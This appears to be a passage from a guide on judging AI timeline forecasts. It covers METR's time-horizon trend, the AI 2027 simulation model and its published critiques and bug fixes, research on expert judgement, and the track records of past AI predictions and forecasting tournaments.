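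METR's trend does less well than Moore's law on the counterfactual resiliency check. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success and works best where a computer can check the answer. If researchers had taken two more years to make this work, or investors had put less money into AI after ChatGPT, the trend would probably have been flatter. Someone who thinks competition between laboratories made both developments inevitable will trust the trend more.

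### Uncertainty about the latest value

The dates in the table also depend on their 12-hour starting value. At the 131-day rate, starting from 5 hours gives November 2027, and starting from 66 hours gives July 2026. The latest value is the right starting point for a random walk, where each shock is permanent, but much of the scatter in METR's series is measurement error, which does not carry over to the next model. Starting from the fitted line, or at least from several recent models, is therefore safer than starting from one striking result.

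In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human time. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would move the forecast by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

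METR's correction of March 2026 had a smaller effect. It cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of growth at the 131-day rate. The table's doubling times predate the correction, but the 12-hour figure includes it. If the correction cut the horizon at the end of a two-year window by the full 20% and left the starting horizon unchanged, an 89-day doubling time would lengthen only to about 93 days.

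A more serious problem is that the tasks are now too easy for the leading models. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has few. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person at least eight hours, it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The forecast of 167 hours is about ten times the longest time METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

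METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results from November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to improve exponentially. But January's revision showed that new tasks can change the growth rate, so an assessor should compare models that METR has tested on both sets of tasks rather than simply join the new results to the old. Once the new set covers enough models, she should work out the growth rate from that set alone.

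### The success rate and real work

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph with this standard does not address reliability at all. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam gives 4 hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the main effect of the stricter standard is to move the predicted date later. Going from 4 to 16 hours takes two doublings, or almost nine months at the rate of one doubling every 131 days.

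It is harder to say what either horizon means for real work. METR acknowledged from the start, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that the measure's connection to real-world impact was unclear. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary ones: a computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative.

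The November results support part of this criticism. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer than coding to what a researcher does when choosing what to work on, and a forecaster cannot assume that progress in coding will carry over to them.

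Naam goes further and argues that AI performance on real work has fallen far behind the trend. From data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research, he calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He says METR's trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long, but those comparison figures come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on another index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. The 4 hours for Mythos is 15 times OpenAI's figure, though the models are different. Much of that gap may come from how each side measures human time. METR uses generally skilled people, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster.

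Naam also says that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. At lower success rates, the horizon seems to have grown faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, but the figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Success also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

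If the gap between METR's tasks and real work is constant, an assessor can correct for it. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 15-fold gap adds about 17 months to a forecast and a 33-fold gap adds about 22. If the gap is widening, no fixed correction will work, and an assessor who wants to forecast AI's effect on research would do better to extrapolate from records of actual research, even though those records cover less than a year.

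## Testing a forecast that comes from a simulation model

Extending a straight line through METR's data ignores anything that might change the trend, such as slower spending or AI that speeds up AI research. Some forecasters therefore build a simulation model, which calculates a date from many inputs, and give each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of dates becomes the forecast's range.

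That range covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model's form, meaning its equations and what it includes. Every run uses the same equations, so a mistake in them affects every run. Suppose a model gives a technology a 60% chance of arriving by 2035. The assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model's form is roughly right, and would give the technology a 20% chance if it isn't. Her overall estimate is then 40%, the average of the two. More runs would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't help her judge how far to trust the model's form.

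To examine both kinds of doubt, she can rerun the model, vary its inputs one at a time and then together, and replace its main curve with another. She can also hindcast it and check whether its output changes when it should. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is a useful example because its code is public and critics ran most of these tests on it.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model that supports this date. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

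Their simpler method extends METR's trend in the horizon for 80% success. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles every 4.5 months at first (80% range 2.5 to 9 months). Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of working time, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

The method also allows the doubling time to change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. The simulation then moves the date earlier because it assumes that better AI speeds up AI research. Smaller adjustments account for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, and for companies having better models than they have released.

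The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for abilities that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasters who use this approach keep discovering new gaps after AI crosses the old ones. Lifland and Jurkovic included a gap for unknown difficulties, so their range accounts for some of this uncertainty. Lifland's median for that gap was 5.5 months, while forecasters from FutureSearch put it at 14.7.

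With Lifland's inputs, the first method gave a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the second gave December 2028. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030.

### Rerunning the model

The assessor should first run the published code with the published inputs and see whether she gets the published dates. Small differences don't matter, because medians from 5,000 runs are not precise to within a month or two, as Lifland warns.

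She should also trace each step of the written argument to a line of code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) did this and found that a prominent step was missing from the code. The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would reach the best human level in 2026, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the curve had informed those choices, and that the forecasters have now made this clear. It also largely agrees that the RE-Bench step served no purpose.

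titotal found a similar problem with a widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons, which did not come from the simulation at all. The authors later discovered that it also contained a coding error. They point out that it showed faster progress in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing new AI systems with it had made their forecast look worse, not better. That is a fair defence of their motives, but readers who judged the model by how well the graph fitted the data were judging something else.

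### Varying the inputs

The most important input to vary is the 10% by which each doubling gets shorter. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, then *n* doublings take

*t* + *tr* + *tr*² + … + *tr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *t*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

As *n* grows, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *t*/(1 − *r*). With a first doubling of four months and *r* = 0.9, the limit is 4/0.1, or 40 months. All further doublings finish within that time, however low the starting horizon or high the target. With the model's own median of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the limit is 45 months.

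The table shows how long it takes to get from 15 minutes to each of three targets if the first doubling takes four months. It leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 65 months | 33 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 93 months | 37 months |

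On the accelerating curve, replacing Jurkovic's target with Lifland's, which is 80 times as high, changes the date by only seven months. The assumed acceleration matters much more. For a 10-year target, the wait is 65 months with no acceleration, 45 if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 33 at 10% and 25 at 15%. METR's data help to set the first doubling time, but the assumed acceleration guarantees a date within 40 months.

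In April 2025, the model used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. Lifland added a range around that figure in May, which moved the median by only one month. A range spread around the same central value will often leave the median nearly unchanged even when the input is important, so the assessor has to change the central value to see how much the input matters.

The assessor also has to vary an assumption widely enough to test whether the forecast depends on it. Lifland and Jurkovic reported that changing the highest possible RE-Bench score from 2.0 to as low as 1.75 or as high as 2.25 made little difference to their fitted curve. titotal pointed out that every value in that range is above 1.5, the score that counted as matching the best human. If the maximum had been 1.4, the curve would never have reached that score.

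Changing one input at a time can miss how inputs interact. An assessor who tested only the accelerating curve would conclude that the target hardly matters, although the same change in target adds 25 months on the steady curve. She should test combinations, especially of inputs that are likely to be wrong together. Lifland and Jurkovic sensibly assumed that the sizes of their gaps were positively correlated.

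Another test is to run the model with a complete set of inputs chosen by someone else. With the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Jurkovic's inputs gave a median of 2027, Lifland's gave 2028 and FutureSearch's gave 2032. All three used the same equations, so the five-year difference comes entirely from their judgements about the inputs.

### Replacing the curve

The arguments given for an accelerating curve are mostly conceptual. The first is that an AI that can do every coding task a person can do, however long the task, has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The second is that later doublings should be easier, because long tasks depend heavily on planning and on noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over between long tasks more easily than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need.

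titotal doubts that this is true of language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. titotal also sees no reason why the horizon should become infinite, since an AI with a horizon of a thousand years would already be extremely powerful.

Even if the authors are right about infinite horizons, their argument shows only that growth must accelerate eventually. Growth might stay steady until well after the horizon a superhuman coder needs. The argument also doesn't imply that each doubling should be shorter than the last by the same percentage. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of different doublings from his own coding experience, his answers implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, but 30% between weeks and years. He kept a single percentage because he could not find a better curve that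 was equally simple.

METR's data were not enough to settle the question either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points then available, and both fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, without endorsing any or treating them as equally likely.

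| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
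| Growth that levels off | never | never |

The first two curves now look wrong. They put the 80% horizon at about 250 working hours by mid-2026, but Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. The other curves are still possible, and their forecasts differ from one another by far more than most changes to the inputs would shift any one of them.

Lifland's update of May 2025 shows how much the form of a model can affect its forecast. With suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, he changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research, so that each doubling of total research effort produced the same amount of progress. This change alone moved the median of the time-horizon method 13 months later. All the changes together moved the median 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029, and the top of the 80% range from 2039 to 2052. The original range included the new median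 but greatly understated the chance of a very late date.

### Running the model backwards

Titotal ran the model backwards from the present to see whether it gave a believable past. This test, called a backcast, was a quicker substitute for a full hindcast.

The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the research that improves algorithms. It was about 1.1 in 2025 and, with Lifland's inputs, rose to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. Running the model back to 2022 gave a multiplier of about 0.6. Since the multiplier is supposed to compare the speed of research with and without AI, this would mean that AI tools had slowed research by 40%. Jurkovic estimated that they had sped it up by 3–30%.

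AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. The program should have subtracted 1 from each multiplier, interpolated between the results and added 1 back, so that it tracked the extra speed due to AI. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

but the code calculated

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. Rerunning the code would not have revealed the bug, because the published dates came from the same faulty code.

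titotal had also found that the accelerating curve fitted past time horizons badly. It fits much better with the bug fixed, though the authors admit that this is largely luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing. They don't think backcasts should count for much, because METR's series is noisy and combines three sets of tasks. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* likewise says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That is reasonable for the time horizons. But no precise data were needed to see that a multiplier of 0.6 was wrong, since it contradicted the authors' own estimate.

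New results can also test a model, but one result may support more than one conclusion. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the horizon was doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. The simulation started from a 15-minute horizon in April, when the simulation model was published, and counting from then gives a shorter doubling time. AI Futures Project puts it at about four months, but it counted 3.2 months between dates that are 4.2 months apart. The correct doubling time is just over five months.

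### Whether the output moves when it should

An assessor can also change an input so drastically that the forecast ought to change, and see whether it does. titotal credits a Reddit user with lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035, even though the model now started from an AI with almost no ability.

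The formula explains why the most likely date stayed about the same. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, adding those doublings delays reaching a 10-year horizon by only seven months. The median moved further because about half of the runs didn't use the accelerating curve.

The authors reply that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time, with a much less capable AI starting from a much longer one. On the simplified curve, starting from 15 nanoseconds causes a delay of more than 140 years if the doubling time must be four months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. A more realistic error, halving the starting horizon, adds about three weeks if the first doubling time stays the same and four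 and a half months if it is adjusted as the authors recommend.

This is a good answer about the starting horizon. It means the starting horizon and the doubling time are not separate inputs, so anyone who changes one in the code has to change the other. It doesn't make the target horizon matter more, because a 1,200-year horizon still arrives less than four months after a 10-year one. People who expect horizons to become infinite will find that short gap natural, while titotal would call it a reason to reject the curve.

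AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Together, the corrections and improvements moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

### The replacement model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but its runs begin in 2012, so each run can be compared with what has happened since then. It no longer uses RE-Bench, it lets the growth rates of computing power and research staff change, and it treats skill at choosing experiments separately from coding skill.

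The new model's median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2032, while the old model's had been 2027 or 2028. Most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The authors say that improving the model changed their views more than the new evidence from 2025 did.

The forecast still assumes this acceleration, with a median of 8% per doubling, and still depends heavily on it. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that this input can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate the input precisely, and prefers more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up research. His own model has 8 parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to test. Part of that reduction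 comes from treating research judgement and software engineering as one skill, which might be the wrong simplification.

### What moved the forecasts of April 2026

By April 2026 the authors were forecasting an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the changes came mostly from the inputs, since the equations stayed much the same. The authors switched to METR's revised tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

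Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update doesn't give the separate effect of each change, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Lowering the target removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at a constant four-month doubling time, but only about seven weeks on the accelerating curve used above. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the whole wait by 27%, so it was probably the more important change.

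METR's data support the new doubling time, but nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs. Opus 4.6 also affected the forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through Kokotajlo's impression of it. The second adjustment may be justified if the model was more useful than he had expected from an AI with its horizon, because a shorter horizon might then be enough. But if he was mainly impressed by how long its tasks were, he counted the same evidence twice. To tell which happened, an assessor could ask him to state in advance what an AI with each target horizon should be able to do in practice, then compare later models with his answers.

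In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added forecasting methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up research. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their forecast dates became only slightly earlier, but that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Agreement between methods gives some reassurance about a model's form, provided the methods don't share a doubtful assumption.

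### The case for a flawed model

The authors argue that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, and that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. They never claimed that anyone should trust their model completely. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is making an assumption about AGI even if she refuses to think about it, because the degree pays off over decades. A model also shows readers which assumptions lead to a date and lets them substitute their own. *The practical value of flawed models* describes doing this with the AI 2027 code by setting the chance of accelerating growth to roughly zero.

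titotal's answer is that a model should have either a strong conceptual justification or a good record against data before people base decisions on it, and that this one had neither. Each added equation needs its own support, and without it a complicated model can simply return its authors' beliefs with an appearance of rigour. titotal has no objection to rough models as an exercise, but thinks that precise dates encourage overconfidence. The better course is to choose plans that will work under extreme uncertainty and won't be disastrous if a forecast is wrong.

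Lifland agrees about robust plans, but replies that choosing one requires some idea of the probabilities. If AGI were equally likely in each of the next thousand years, a sensible plan would be very different from one that took short timelines seriously. He is right, but the probabilities don't have to come from a model with dozens of inputs. A few simple curves, each with a stated weight, would also provide them.

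The strongest evidence for publishing a model is that outsiders found mistakes in Lifland's. titotal found a bug that changed the forecast by nine months, which would have been impossible if Lifland had announced 2027 on instinct. However, in December 2025 Lifland thought that his overall forecast of 2030, which relied on his own judgement, looked more accurate than the 2028 from the benchmarks-and-gaps method. He had chosen the later date partly to allow for errors he didn't know about. He made a similar allowance for the new model, moving its date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes and a shortage of training data.

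## Judging the forecaster's expertise and track record

Lifland used his own judgement to set many of his model's inputs and to allow for mistakes in the model. Every forecast relies on someone's judgement at some point, and the assessor has to decide how far to trust it. She should first consider the task, because people learn to judge some things well and others hardly at all, however able they are. She should then look at the forecaster's record, which for AI timelines is usually too short to be much evidence of skill.

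### Whether the task suits experts

In the 1980s, psychologists who studied decisions tended to find experts biased and unreliable, while cognitive scientists found them highly skilled. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that both were right about the experts they studied. The psychologists had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, whose subject matter stays the same. In Shanteau's theory, an expert needs knowledge, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies and a suitable task, and he argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

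Armstrong and colleagues reproduce his list of ten task properties that go with good expert performance. The table applies them to forecasting the date of AGI in 2026.

| Property that favours experts | Does forecasting the date of AGI have it? |
|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | No |
| The judgement is about things, not behaviour | Partly: it concerns machines, but also how much companies will spend on them |
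| Experts agree on what they are judging | No: they define AGI differently |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Unknown: it depends on how many new ideas AGI needs |
| People expect some errors | Yes |
| The task repeats | No |
| Feedback is available | Not on the date, but on some intermediate steps |
| Objective analysis is possible | Partly |
| The problem splits into parts | Partly: forecasters disagree about what the parts are |
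| Decision aids are common | Increasingly, as trend data and simulation models |

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought that tolerance of errors was the only condition for good expert judgement that AI timeline forecasting clearly met. Conditions have improved a little since then, because Cotra's model and the AI Futures Project's models split the question into parts, and METR's tests give forecasters a result to check every few months. A forecaster who regularly predicts METR's time horizons can learn how fast they tend to grow, but not what time horizon amounts to AGI, because nobody has yet seen AGI.

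*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition works, agreed on both conditions despite expecting to disagree.

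Firefighting commanders meet both conditions. Klein found that they usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. They could do this because they drew on more than ten years of real and simulated fires. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could also spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

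A forecaster's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as sure about each new candidate. An assessor should therefore give no extra weight to a forecaster's certainty, even if it is sincere.

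An assessor should judge how predictable the particular question is, because fields contain both predictable and unpredictable questions. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts among the tasks where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. That now looks too sweeping, since the specialists in the 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues kept much of their skill at forecasting nuclear proliferation over 25 years. In a study of weather forecasting, *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart and colleagues (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters.

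Experts facing a bad task can also break the problem up, practise on related questions that resolve quickly, or state a rule and use it to make the forecast. A 1970 experiment described by Kahneman and Klein shows why a rule can help. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then built a statistical model of each clinician by estimating how much weight they gave each scale. On new patients, the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no extra information, but unlike the clinicians, they treated similar patients alike every time.

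If an expert gives only a date, an assessor can ask which factors it depends on and how much it would move if each one changed. She can then use the answers as a rule to work out the date herself. This removes inconsistency in how the expert applies the rule, but not errors in the rule itself.

### The 95 timeline predictions

Armstrong and Sotala looked for evidence that AI timelines are as poor as the theory suggests. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and collected 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the source reported several.

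These rules are reasonable, but they can create differences that the speakers didn't intend. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "within about 100 years" could become a prediction of 50 years, while "in about 100 years" stays at 100, even though two people who said these things probably didn't disagree by 50 years.

The predictions of AI's arrival that Armstrong and Sotala studied disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and from people known to have been wrong. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little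 support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016). The public spreadsheet had a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, but no column for whether the person was an expert. Of the predictions, 62 had the "expert authority" entry and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding came from this error.

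"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his predicted date therefore counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was in the non-expert group, while the journalist Brad Darrach was in the expert group. Five people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups, which was bound to make the groups look somewhat alike.

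Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the column was still a rough guide to expertise, but it was too rough to support the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the claim, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so neither paper is good evidence for it.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. Predictions with short timelines have more time to fail, so they are overrepresented among the failures. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with an invented example much like the following. Suppose that in 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011, thirty people each predict when AI will arrive, and every time ten of them say it is 10 years away, ten say 20 and ten say 30. By 2012, all thirty predictions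 from 1981 have failed, as have twenty from 1991 and ten from 2001. Half of the sixty failures are 10-year predictions and only a sixth are 30-year ones, although people made equal numbers of each.

Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons than predictions as a whole, even if people's forecasting habits never change. In Armstrong and Sotala's data the two groups had similar horizons, which suggests that later predictions differed from earlier ones. This similarity doesn't show that later predictors repeated the old mistakes.

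### What survives of the test

The disagreement remains, because it doesn't depend on who counted as an expert. If one person predicts 2030 and another predicts 2080, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. The clustering also remains, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made them. Armstrong later redid his analysis with people sorted by occupation. AI researchers, AGI researchers and futurists all still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, although AGI researchers were more optimistic than AI researchers.

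AI Impacts cleaned the data on AI predictions by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some other entries, and by adding a few that were missing. This left 65 predictions. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI to be about equally far away, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave times shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

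AI Impacts points out that a reasonable forecaster can keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away, so people who say in every decade that it is about 25 years away aren't necessarily ignoring the evidence. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, will always give a median of about 23 years. She could say so in 1980 and again in 2010 without contradicting herself. It would be fair to say she ignored the evidence only if she learned something in those thirty years that should have changed the 3%.

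Even with the right column, the test could not have compared accuracy, because it compared only the dates people gave, and two groups can give similar dates for very different reasons. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that experts might still be more accurate. The main reason to doubt expert timelines is still the nature of the task. The only further reason from the database is that experts disagree a great deal.

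### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

An individual's record is more useful when the person made many predictions for the same date. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted what technology would be like in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided his predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them in random order. A statement counted as correct if it came true by 2011.

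The nine volunteers made 531 assessments of Kurzweil's predictions, rating 27% "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". They could not classify the other 11%. Kurzweil's score is therefore 42% if "weakly true" counts as correct and 27% if it doesn't. Leaving out the unclassifiable assessments raises the 42% to about 48%. A separate group of online volunteers rated 57% false or weakly false, compared with 46% for the nine, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

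Kurzweil's own figures, from reviews he commissioned, were much higher, at 102 correct out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). The totals differ because there is no single correct way to divide a book into predictions, and splitting a successful prediction into three parts produces three successes. Such choices may explain some of the gap between 86% and 42%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

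Armstrong and colleagues call Kurzweil's 42% accuracy impressive because many of his predictions were specific. One was that people would be harvesting the internet's unused computing power to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They may be right, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communication came true, although those forecasts had 33 years to come true and were graded by different people. To know how good Kurzweil's 42% is, we would need another computing expert's judgements, made in 1999, of whether the same 172 statements would come true.

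The difference between the two counts is more informative than either. Unlike most AI forecasters, Kurzweil had a large set of predictions that came due within ten years. If he believed that 86% of them had come true, he had little reason to change his methods. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his underlying model, the continued exponential improvement of computing, deserves more trust than his personal judgement. An assessor can test any forecaster the same way, by asking which of their past predictions failed and why, then comparing the answer with an outsider's grades.

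### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Kurzweil gave few probabilities, so nobody can compute his Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a better record. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

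Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The most and least accurate groups among them were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. College-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

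Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. An assessor who can consult several competent forecasters should usually combine their forecasts before worrying about who has the best credentials.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results of three language-model tests and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

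| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, an assessor could multiply the four ratios to get a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the specialists' favour. If she had started with equal confidence in the two groups, she would now be 98% confident in the specialists' probabilities. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in AI systems. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio is about 3 and she should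 be only 75% confident.

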